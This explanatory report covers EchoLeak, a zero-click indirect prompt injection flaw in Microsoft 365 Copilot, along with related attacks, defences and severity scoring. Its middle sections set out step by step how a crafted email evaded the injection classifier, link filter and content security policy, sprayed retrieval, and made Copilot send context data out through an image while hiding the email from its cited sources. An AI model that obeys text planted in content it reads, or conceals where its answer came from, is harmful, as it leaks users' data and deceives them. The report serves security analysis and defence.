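# EchoLeak and zero-click prompt injection in government office copilots

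## Office AI assistants and indirect prompt injection

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's paid AI assistant for office work, which can read a user's mail, files and chats. (Microsoft's consumer chatbot, also called Copilot, is a different product.) An outsider could use the flaw to extract an organisation's internal data by sending one crafted email, which the recipient did not have to open. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

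Researchers have since found related flaws in Copilot and rival assistants, while public bodies were buying these tools. The US House of Representatives banned Copilot in 2024 and reversed the ban in 2025. An official deciding whether to buy an assistant may base the decision on the fact that a flaw was repaired, that the cloud service was authorised, or that another institution banned the tool. How useful each fact is depends on how an office assistant puts an answer together.

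### One question, from the prompt to the screen

When an official types "what is the status of project X?" into Copilot, the language model that writes the answer has learned from general text, not from the project's files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that models usually do badly on such questions. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Microsoft calls this grounding.

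Microsoft explains in its guide for administrators how Copilot answers a question. Copilot first queries Microsoft Graph, the interface that Microsoft's services use to reach an organisation's mail, documents and chats. The search runs under the signed-in official's permissions, so it does not return files that the official may not open. Copilot adds the passages it finds to the question, sends both to the model, and returns the model's answer to the app in which the official asked.

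The model's context is all the text it has when it answers, which consists of the question, the passages and any earlier messages. For a question about project X, the context might contain three paragraphs of a progress report, a colleague's chat message about the budget, and a contractor's email explaining a delay. On a support page, Microsoft lists Copilot's sources as emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and anything the user attaches. Work IQ, the switch that lets Copilot draw on work data, is on by default for users with the paid licence.

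The app then displays the answer. The model's text contains formatting marks, which the browser or app turns into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the browser requests it from a server at whatever address the text gives, without waiting for a click. The request includes anything written into that address, so displaying an answer is a possible exit route for the organisation's data.

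Copilot searches with the official's access rights. Permission checks therefore keep the official from seeing colleagues' restricted files, but they don't block a stranger's email in the official's inbox, because the official is entitled to read it.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection mixes an attacker's text with trusted instructions in one prompt, so that the model acts on the attacker's text. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types something that overrides the developer's instructions. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) traces the discovery to the company Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI in May 2022. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, named it later that year.

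In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no access to the assistant writes text that it will read later. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*, showing the attack on Bing's chatbot and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. Text on a web page open beside the Bing sidebar could steer the chatbot even if the user could not see the text. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text for a search to find, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it. Their example of active delivery, two years before EchoLeak became public, was an email to someone whose mail program has a language model built in.

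People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to produce output that its vendor forbids. The difference matters to buyers because a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while indirect injection harms the user by letting an attacker use their data and access rights.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Developers put labels around the user's message, the retrieved documents and the model's own earlier output, and they train the model to give each a different level of authority. But these labels are text or text-like signals in the same stream as everything else. Once the model starts processing, "everything is concatenated together" (Willison, 2025). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard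 security boundary.

The style of a text can affect the role a model assigns to it more than its label does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect whether the model treats a piece of text as coming from the user, a document, or its own reasoning. They trained the classifiers on identical passages under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then labelled an entire conversation as coming from the user, the classifiers still scored the parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and 2% user text.

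Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but another test gives stronger evidence of causation. When the team rewrote forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

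Better training might shrink the problem. Whether it could remove it is a question about the architecture, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it could not. Suppose that some test looks at the model's internal representation of a passage and has to decide whether the passage came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest error rate that any such test can reach is

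*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a distance of 0.98 even the best possible test misjudges one passage in a hundred. Errors vanish only when there is no overlap at all.

Trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap at the raw input, since a model turns the word "please" into the same string of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, each representation also reflects the surrounding words and labels, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. Training might therefore be able to separate the two completely. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make this look unlikely for present models but do not rule it out. The theorem also does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels, or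 designs in which a program outside the model decides what the model's output may trigger.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough, because ordinary mail is full of legitimate requests. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command to detect, and the assistant often cannot check whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it blocks honest refunds, but if it accepts them, it also grants fraudulent ones. They call the argument informal, but one of their tests gives it some support. They asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, only to summarise what was pending in a user's mail, while giving it a tool for sending replies. It sent a reply about half the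 time, whether or not the email made any claim to authority.

Abdelnabi, who was also on Greshake's team in 2023, and Bagdasarian accept that separating instructions from data is a sound aim for simple uses. The question about project X is one such use, because Copilot can report what a contractor's email says without following any instructions in it. The difficulty they describe grows as vendors let assistants act on mail as well as summarise it. Even for the simple case, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open research problem and adds "if attainable".

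### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Many websites build commands in SQL, the language of databases, from what visitors type into a form. If a site pastes that text directly into the command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL in the surname box and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses the command before the surname is filled in. The database can then treat the surname only as a value, whatever it contains.

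Willison chose the name prompt injection because of this shared cause, the joining of trusted and untrusted text. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against taking the parallel with SQL injection any further. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent cure. A database can keep commands separate from values, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a single sequence, so a program has no separate place to put the email safely. He considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

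He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with wide powers that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only limit the damage. He advises them to put fixed, conventional safeguards around the model and, where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, to consider whether it should use a language model at all.

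He recommends, among other rules, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea he credits to a discussion between Willison and another developer. If the rule were applied strictly to project X, Copilot would lose access to the progress report as soon as the contractor's email entered the context. This would be safe, but the official would get a much poorer answer.

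The NCSC returned to the subject in August 2026 with interim advice on AI agents, which Mascellino (2026) reported on the 20th in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice, which formal guidance will replace, mainly addresses systems that act with more autonomy than Copilot needs to answer a question. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, writes that the centre tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards or solely on prompting, and to deny network access by default where they can. Turner reports nothing that softens the December 2025 judgement.

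### Three conditions for data theft

A model may sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that must all hold for an organisation to lose data this way: the system has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it has some way to send data out.

An assistant with access to a mailbox meets the conditions of private data and untrusted content by design, because the mailbox holds confidential correspondence and anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Organisations buy the assistant for its access to that correspondence. An organisation could switch Work IQ off so that Copilot answers without using mail or files, but it could not then answer questions about project X.

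Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on whether the assistant can send data out. Willison lists images that load automatically, links that the user might click and calls to other online services as possible routes, and he considers the possibilities almost limitless. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported the image route, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Vendors fixed nearly all the cases that Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route. This left the underlying weakness in place, so a later researcher who found another route could exploit it again. Willison thinks filters that look for hidden instructions in incoming text do little to change this, because stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

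The three conditions apply only to data theft. Injected text can also do harm without sending data out. Rehberger reports that text in an email could make Copilot refuse to summarise the email, or could take effect only when a particular person read it. An email that made Copilot report a project as on schedule when it was months late would mislead staff.

### What zero-click means

In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link in its answer, using invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the victim clicked the link, so the attack was not zero-click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

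A zero-click attack does not require the victim to act on the attacker's message by opening the email, following a link, downloading an attachment or replying. The victim may still have to use the assistant in the normal way. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for EchoLeak, the attacker cannot query Copilot and can only send content to the organisation, while the victim is an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot work questions. The attack works only if the email gets past the spam filter and Copilot's search selects it as relevant to one of those questions, so it fails if the employee never uses Copilot.

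*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's assistant Gemini, applies a stricter standard for zero-click attacks. It scores the user's part in an attack from 3 for no interaction to 0 for heavy involvement. An attack that waits for a frequent request, such as a question about recent emails, scores 2, so EchoLeak would fall one point short of zero-click. That point changes the paper's estimate of how likely an attack is by only a sixth of a point on a three-point scale, because the estimate averages six factors.

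Organisations train their staff not to open suspicious messages or click on strange links, but that training does not protect against an attack that starts when an employee asks the AI assistant about a project.

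## EchoLeak: how one email could make Copilot send out data

Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, was the research team of a start-up called Aim Security and is now called Cato AI Labs. Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the researchers took about three months to work out how Copilot operates. Microsoft had several safeguards to stop an outsider's email from making Copilot send data to a server outside the organisation. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the team's head, Itay Ravia (2025), describes how the researchers got past them one by one.

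### The injection classifier

An injection classifier is a model that screens incoming text for hidden instructions. Microsoft's, called the XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifier, was meant to stop hostile text before it reached the model that writes Copilot's answers.

Aim's email got past the classifier because it read as advice to its recipient, with no mention of Copilot, assistants or AI. Office mail is full of messages telling people how to handle a task. Ravia considers an email like Aim's inherently hard to detect, though not impossible. He also blames a shortage of training data, because an injection can take any topic, tone or language and good collections of real ones are scarce.

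More training data would help a classifier recognize unfamiliar phrasing, but it would not settle what to do with a sentence that is harmless when an employee reads it and harmful when Copilot does. A classifier strict enough to block every such sentence would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the same dilemma in their travel refund example.

Microsoft has kept the approach and added an earlier screening step. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would look for prompt injection in incoming messages and automatically quarantine those it rates as high-confidence threats. This should work best against crude attacks. An email written like Aim's is the least likely to be rated a high-confidence threat.

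### The removal of outside links

Besides getting instructions to the model, the attacker needed a way to get data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, but it could write a link. If the model puts confidential text into a link's address and the employee clicks the link, the browser sends that text to the server at that address, and the server logs it.

Microsoft had anticipated this with a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee could click them, but left internal links in place. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a convention that has more than one notation for a link, and the filter recognized the usual notation but missed another.

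The software that removed links had no rule for some notations that the software that displayed them could interpret. This part of the attack did not depend on how language models behave, and a web developer of twenty years ago would have recognised the mistake. Willison gives Microsoft credit for having a filter at all, but thinks Microsoft forgot the lesser-known format.

At this stage Aim had a working theft that still needed a click, so a wary employee could have prevented it.

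### The need for a click

With a picture, the data could leave without a click, because browsers request pictures automatically. Copilot's filter was supposed to remove outside images as well as outside links, but it had the same gap for both. Aim could therefore have the model include a picture in its answer, with the stolen text in the picture's address.

The click had worked as a safeguard, though Microsoft never built it as one, because it put a person between the model's output and the outside world. An image loads automatically, so the employee has nothing to decide. Reddy and Gujral add that the employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken picture, and people see those every day.

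### The content security policy

The browser still blocked images from an attacker's server because of Copilot's content security policy. Such a policy lists the addresses from which a web page may load images and other material, and the browser enforces it whatever the page contains. Copilot's list had about thirty entries for images, nearly all for Microsoft's own services.

More than a third of the entries allowed every address under a given domain, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch outside material on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites and documents. The browser could request the picture through SharePoint, which would then contact the attacker's server and pass on the stolen text. This route had a serious drawback for an attacker, because the victim first had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The researchers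 searched again and found a similar function in Microsoft Teams that required no action by the victim.

Willison calls the Teams function an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address they name. Ravia gives a different and fuller explanation, writing that the browser would not have followed a redirect when it expected an image. The route worked because Microsoft's server, not the employee's browser, made the second request, and a content security policy governs only the browser. An organisation that monitored its own network would presumably have seen a browser asking Teams for a picture, which is normal traffic in any office that uses Teams.

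The list recorded who owned each address, but security depended on what the service at that address would do for a caller. Superhuman, an AI mail program, had the same problem in January 2026. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an email could make the program send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. Superhuman's policy allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store text that arrives in an image request, as Willison (2026) explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*.

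Security engineers often distinguish probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that is right most of the time, from deterministic ones, which apply a fixed rule. Microsoft tells developers to combine the two and to expect some injections to succeed. EchoLeak got past both. The link filter and the content security policy were fixed rules that worked as written but covered too few cases, and a gap in a fixed rule works every time an attacker uses it. In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, which leaves out methods that are not yet known.

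### The naming of sources

Copilot normally lists the documents and messages an answer draws on. An employee who asked about annual leave and saw a stranger's email among the sources might have become suspicious and reported it.

Aim's email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out of the answer's list of sources. This safeguard failed because the model that was following the attacker's text also helped choose which sources to name. If the search software had compiled the list from what it retrieved, the email's text could not have kept it off the list. Even then, the list could only have helped the employee discover the theft afterwards, because the browser sends the data when it fetches the picture, as it displays the answer.

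### Retrieval spraying

The attack works only if Copilot's search selects the email. Goldman reports that Copilot reads a user's mail in the background. In Ravia's account, an employee's question triggers the search, so the attacker has to write an email that will match a question the employee hasn't asked yet.

Many search systems of this kind work with embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage of text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software treats the question in the same way and compares it with every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

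sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

where *q* is the vector of the question and *p* that of a passage. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software then puts the few highest-scoring passages into the context.

A short email is one passage with one vector, so it scores well only for questions close to its subject. Software splits a long email into several passages, each with its own vector. The long email reaches the context if any of them scores higher than the weakest genuine passage that would otherwise have been selected. Aim calls exploiting this "RAG spraying", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

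Suppose an assistant selects three passages for every question. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern of an embedding model that gives even unrelated texts a score a little over 0.7.

| Question | Weakest of the three genuine passages | Email about travel expenses only | Best passage of an email covering leave, expenses and laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much leave do I have left? | 0.84 | 0.73 | **0.87** |
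| How do I claim a train fare? | 0.85 | **0.88** | **0.88** |
| Who orders new laptops? | 0.83 | 0.72 | **0.86** |
| What is the status of project X? | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The email about travel expenses enters Copilot's context for one of the four questions, and the single email covering three subjects enters it for three. Neither matches the question about project X, but information about the project may still be at risk. An official may ask about project X in the morning and about leave that afternoon in the same conversation, and the earlier answer will still be in the context when the email enters it.

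Aim's demonstration used the plain version of this idea, one long email with sections on routine matters such as onboarding and leave. The researchers had also considered a subtler version, based on slight, random changes to a text. When they compared a text with its altered copy using an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity fell as low as 0.7, below the model's score for "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". A language model can still understand the altered copy, so an attacker could in principle spread many copies of one message across the whole range of possible questions. Aim did not pursue this because Microsoft does not publish which embedding model Copilot uses. Ravia says that Copilot may not rank passages by vectors this way.

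Choosing common topics matters a great deal. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted hostile text in eleven standard search collections. The search never selected it for an ordinary question unless they had first adapted the text to that question. Copilot did select Aim's email for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not say how many questions the team tried or how many succeeded. The demonstration shows that spraying could work against Copilot, but not how often it would have worked against an official with ten thousand messages.

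### LLM scope violation

Ravia thinks the real warning sign, more than any of the safeguards the email passed, was that text from outside the organisation directed the model to material unrelated to the email. Aim calls this an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

His comparison comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. Some Unix programs have a setting called suid, which makes them run with the rights of the program's owner, no matter who starts them. Ordinary users need such a program to change their own passwords because they can't write to the password file directly. If an attacker with few rights tricks a suid program into doing something else, the program does it with the owner's rights. In EchoLeak, the email came from a stranger and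 should have had no rights, but Copilot had the employee's rights, so the email could reach the employee's data through Copilot.

This is another example of the confused deputy, the older idea that the NCSC prefers for thinking about prompt injection. Willison doubts that the pattern needs a new name because he thinks it happens for the same reason as every other prompt injection: trusted and untrusted text are joined together.

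Ravia defends the term by comparing it to "buffer overflow", a broad class of programming error in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. Naming one member of the class, the stack overflow, helped engineers devise a specific protection against it. He hopes a narrower name will do the same here. Aim had a commercial interest in the idea, since it was selling a product to detect scope violations.

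Willison is right about the cause, but Ravia has a point about defence, because the term shifts attention from the email's wording to the sources an answer combines. Deciding whether a sentence sounds like an instruction takes judgement, and Aim's email got through by exploiting that. Ordinary software can record whether a passage came from outside the organisation and whether the same answer draws on internal files. A safeguard built on those records would not have depended on the email's wording, but it would also have had to restrict many legitimate answers, including any that combined a contractor's email with an internal progress report.

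Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix needs either mandatory controls around the model or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly.

### What could leak

The attack could send out anything that was in Copilot's context along with the email. Ravia lists the whole conversation so far, everything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files, sites and Teams chats, and details that Copilot loads at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not see any of this and did not need to know what to ask for, because Aim's email relied on the model to pick out the most sensitive item. A more capable model would therefore have made the attack more effective.

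The attack could not reach documents that the employee had no right to open, because Copilot's search still ran under the employee's permissions. It also could not reach anything that Copilot had not retrieved in that conversation. As Aim describes it, the chain took some of the material the employee was working on, and it could do so again each time a question led Copilot to retrieve the email.

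Copilot was fully authorised to read the data that EchoLeak exposed, so an audit of access rights would have found nothing wrong. Goldman's article, however, defines a scope violation as tricking a model into exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle. EchoLeak broke confidentiality, not integrity, which in security means that nobody has altered the data. Ravia nevertheless writes of a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity".

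Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no setting available to administrators would have prevented EchoLeak. Aim's own question-and-answer page on EchoLeak contradicts him. It attributes the problem to Copilot's default configuration, and mentions that Office lets organisations keep Copilot away from external email or use data loss prevention tags, which restrict what software may do with marked documents. If the first setting works as described, it would have kept Aim's email out of Copilot's context. Few organisations would have chosen it in advance, because an assistant that ignores outside email is much less useful to anyone who deals with the public or with suppliers.

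### Was it the first?

Aim presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, and Reddy and Gujral put "First Real-World" in their title, but several earlier cases nearly fit these descriptions.

The closest earlier attack is the one-click Copilot flaw of 2024, which Rehberger found and described in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He reported one component in January, and Microsoft closed the case a day later as low severity. In February he submitted a complete attack, and his demonstrations extracted sales figures and login codes. It went further than the attack Aim described, because it made Copilot search for more messages rather than taking what was already in the context. But it worked only if the employee used Copilot on the hostile item and then clicked the link in its answer. Microsoft did not explain its July fix. Rehberger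 noticed only that his demonstrations had stopped working and that Copilot no longer seemed to display links.

Security researcher Michael Bargury showed another attack on Copilot at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. When a user asked for a summary of an email, hidden text in the email made Copilot search company files, as Willison recounts in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. This attack also needed the user to click, and the click revealed only the answer to one yes-or-no question about the files.

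The no-click part was older still. In the spring of 2023 Rehberger found that a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat send out other text from the page, along with a summary of the conversation, through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft's fix that June included a content security policy, he writes in *Bing Chat*, another Embrace The Red post. A few months later he and two colleagues did much the same to Google's Bard with a shared document. Bard already had a content security policy, but they got around it with a Google service that the policy allowed and that could record the contents of the image request, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. Google had fixed the problem by 19 October 2023.

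So two of EchoLeak's cleverest steps, the automatic image and the detour through the vendor's own permitted service, had worked together against another company's assistant more than a year before Aim reported its findings to Microsoft. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the Bing and Bard cases, though, the user had to have the hostile page or document open or bring it into the chat. With EchoLeak, the assistant's own search retrieved the hostile email while answering an unrelated question. That combination matters because it removes a careful employee's last chance to act differently, and it is new among the cases here, so the claim that EchoLeak was first holds in that narrow sense.

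Reddy and Gujral use "real-world" to mean that the attack worked on a product in commercial use. They write that there were no confirmed breaches from attacks of this kind before EchoLeak, but there was none from EchoLeak either, since Microsoft says that no customer was affected. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click chains in Copilot in December 2026.

### Defences proposed after the event

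Reddy and Gujral assess eight defences against six elements of the attack and mark where each should succeed or fail. They expect four to stop the zero-click leak: a list of permitted link addresses, a stricter content security policy, human approval before Copilot uses external content, and an image server that fetches only pictures whose addresses carry a valid signature and have not expired. They expect the other four to fail when used alone: labelling outside text in the prompt, answering from internal sources by default, restricting the format of the model's output, and monitoring what leaves the network.

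The table's entries are forecasts. Its caption describes it as theoretical, and the two authors say they worked from public material, did not reproduce the attack and ran no experiments. The paper also says that a tick means full coverage "in our tests", which cannot be right if there were no tests. Some entries also seem inconsistent with the text. The authors write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet the table lists answering from internal sources by default as failing against the zero-click leak. They may have assumed that the hostile text had already reached the model by some other path, but they do not say so.

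The labelling proposal deserves particular caution. The paper suggests that firmly separating external from internal content could have blocked the attack, and it offers tags around external text as one way to do this. Ye and colleagues have since measured how readily a model disregards such labels when the style of the text conflicts with them.

Their general direction is sounder than the individual ticks. Of the four defences they expect to work, three restrict where data can go and the fourth puts a person back into the process, and none needs the model to recognise an attack. Making the content security policy "stricter" is the difficult part, since Copilot already had one when Aim got past it. To make the policy's list safe, Microsoft would have to know, for each of about thirty entries, whether any service behind it will fetch an outside address for anyone who asks. Eleven of those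 entries covered every address under a domain name, including any that Microsoft might add later.

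## How EchoLeak was reported, rated and repaired

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but in May found further security problems around the flaw. Reddy and Gujral date the finished repair to May, as does Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Nobody gives the exact days of the report or the repair, so the repair took between three and five months.

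Gruss called the delay "on the (very) high side". He said the flaw was so new that it took time to get the right Microsoft teams involved and explain it to them. The attack also passed through a classifier, a link filter, a browser policy and a Teams function, and presumably no single team was responsible for all four. Microsoft does not mention the delay in the statement Goldman quotes, so the explanation comes only from Aim, but Aim had no obvious reason to make excuses for Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral write of "emergency patches", which seems inconsistent with the timeline in their paper.

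Aim kept the flaw secret until Microsoft had fixed it. Publishing earlier would have given attackers a method while customers had no fix to install. But because customers didn't know about the flaw, they could not decide that spring whether to keep Copilot away from their most sensitive mailboxes.

### Two severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Scorers publish their judgements as a string of abbreviations called a vector. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, reproduces both vectors. The table gives them in words:

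| Judgement | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | **Low** | **None** |
| Harm to availability | None | None |

The first four entries describe how easy the attack is. Both scorers judged that the attacker works over a network, faces no special obstacles, needs no account and needs no action by a user. CVSS version 3.1 gives each answer a fixed weight and multiplies them:

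Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three entries describe the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). High harm to confidentiality weighs 0.56, low harm to integrity 0.22, and no harm 0. The formula combines them into one figure, *L*:

*L* = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

This gives 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568 for Microsoft and 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 for NIST. The remaining entry, scope (S), records whether the harm crosses a security boundary, and it decides which formula comes next. For unchanged scope, NIST's choice:

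Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
Score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to **7.5**

For changed scope, Microsoft's choice:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to **9.3**

The 1.8-point gap comes entirely from the judgements on scope and integrity. Putting only Microsoft's scope value into NIST's vector would give 8.6, and putting in only its integrity value would give 8.2. Critical starts at 9.0, so EchoLeak reaches that rating only with both of Microsoft's judgements.

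Microsoft and NIST both scored the attack as needing no user interaction, but this is debatable too, because an employee has to ask Copilot something before the email can have any effect. If that counted as user interaction, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5.

### Did the attack cross a boundary?

In CVSS, scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. A typical case is a program that breaks out of a virtual machine and reaches the host computer.

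NIST explained its choice in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2025* (2025), which compares NIST's judgements with Microsoft's. On EchoLeak, its analysts wrote "No identification of security boundaries being crossed", the same wording they used for all twelve flaws in the comparison whose scope Microsoft had marked as changed. It therefore looks like a standing response to Microsoft's brief descriptions rather than a considered view of AI assistants. Microsoft's public description of EchoLeak is one sentence about "AI command injection" that discloses information over a network, and it names no boundary.

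There is still a good case for NIST's answer. No access control failed, since Copilot read only what the employee could open. The data's leaving the organisation does not prove NIST wrong, because this happens in every leak and CVSS already counts it under confidentiality.

The argument for Microsoft's answer is that Copilot was a confused deputy, because a stranger's email directed software that had the employee's rights. Anyone running an office would say the email crossed a boundary. But a boundary counts under CVSS only if some mechanism enforces it, and nothing enforced this one inside the model's context.

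Microsoft has not always scored Copilot flaws this way. It marked scope as unchanged for a disclosure flaw in Copilot's Business Chat and scored it 7.5, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025). It gave another Copilot disclosure flaw the same vector and 9.3 score as EchoLeak, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). A difference between the two flaws may justify the different scores, but the short public descriptions do not show one.

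NIST's analysts identified no impact on integrity, and the attack altered no stored file. But it did alter Copilot's answer, which employees rely on, by adding a picture and leaving the hostile email out of the sources. Low harm to integrity seems a fair description. Ravia's phrase about a complete compromise of data integrity would mean high harm, which would bring the score to 10 when combined with Microsoft's other judgements.

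Other officials also had trouble classifying the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first rated the flaw's technical impact as partial and had changed the rating to total by 14 June. The partial rating fits Ravia's account better, since the attack reached only what was in Copilot's context. In February 2026 the flaw's official weakness class changed from command injection to a broader class of injection errors.

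Organisations use these scores mainly to decide which repairs to install first. With EchoLeak they had nothing to install, so the difference between 7.5 and 9.3 did not affect administrators' work. A buyer who uses scores to compare products should read the vectors, because two products with the same weakness can get scores almost two points apart depending on who scored them.

### The evidence that no customer was affected

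In the statement to Goldman, a Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue so that Microsoft could address it "before our customers were impacted". Microsoft also wrote in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia writes that Aim knows of no affected customers and that Microsoft has confirmed there were none. CISA recorded exploitation as "none".

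The claim that there were no victims rests on Microsoft rather than on four independent confirmations. Aim could know only that it had heard of no victims, and it relied on Microsoft for anything firmer. CISA's entry is a single word with no evidence attached.

Microsoft was in a position to check whether anyone had exploited the flaw. In Aim's final version of the attack, the stolen text had to pass through Microsoft's own Teams service. If Microsoft logged those requests and kept the logs, it could have searched for ones that began in a Copilot answer and led to an unfamiliar server. It could also have searched any stored answers for images in the notation that its filter had missed. Aim reported several versions of the attack, so a thorough search would have had to cover all of them. Microsoft mentions no such search in its statement to Goldman or in the public record of the flaw. Its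 assurance might mean that it searched and found nothing, or only that no customer had complained.

A customer could do much less. It could search its mailboxes for long messages from outside that covered many unrelated office subjects, like the one Aim used. A match would be strong evidence of an attempt, but another attacker might have written something quite different, so an empty search would prove little. If the customer had kept Copilot's answers, it could also check them for odd images. Its network logs would be the least useful, because the theft would have looked like ordinary use of Teams.

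Somebody would probably have noticed traces of widespread theft, but a few thefts from chosen mailboxes might have gone unnoticed. A ministry has more reason than most organisations to worry about these. A foreign intelligence service could also spend months studying Copilot, as Aim's researchers did.

Automated forecasts do not help here. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for EchoLeak was under 0.4% in July 2025 and about 7% in November 2026, about eighteen months after Microsoft's repair.

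### A repair that customers cannot inspect

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so every customer got the repair without doing anything. This is an advantage over software that customers must update themselves, where some organisations leave known flaws open for years.

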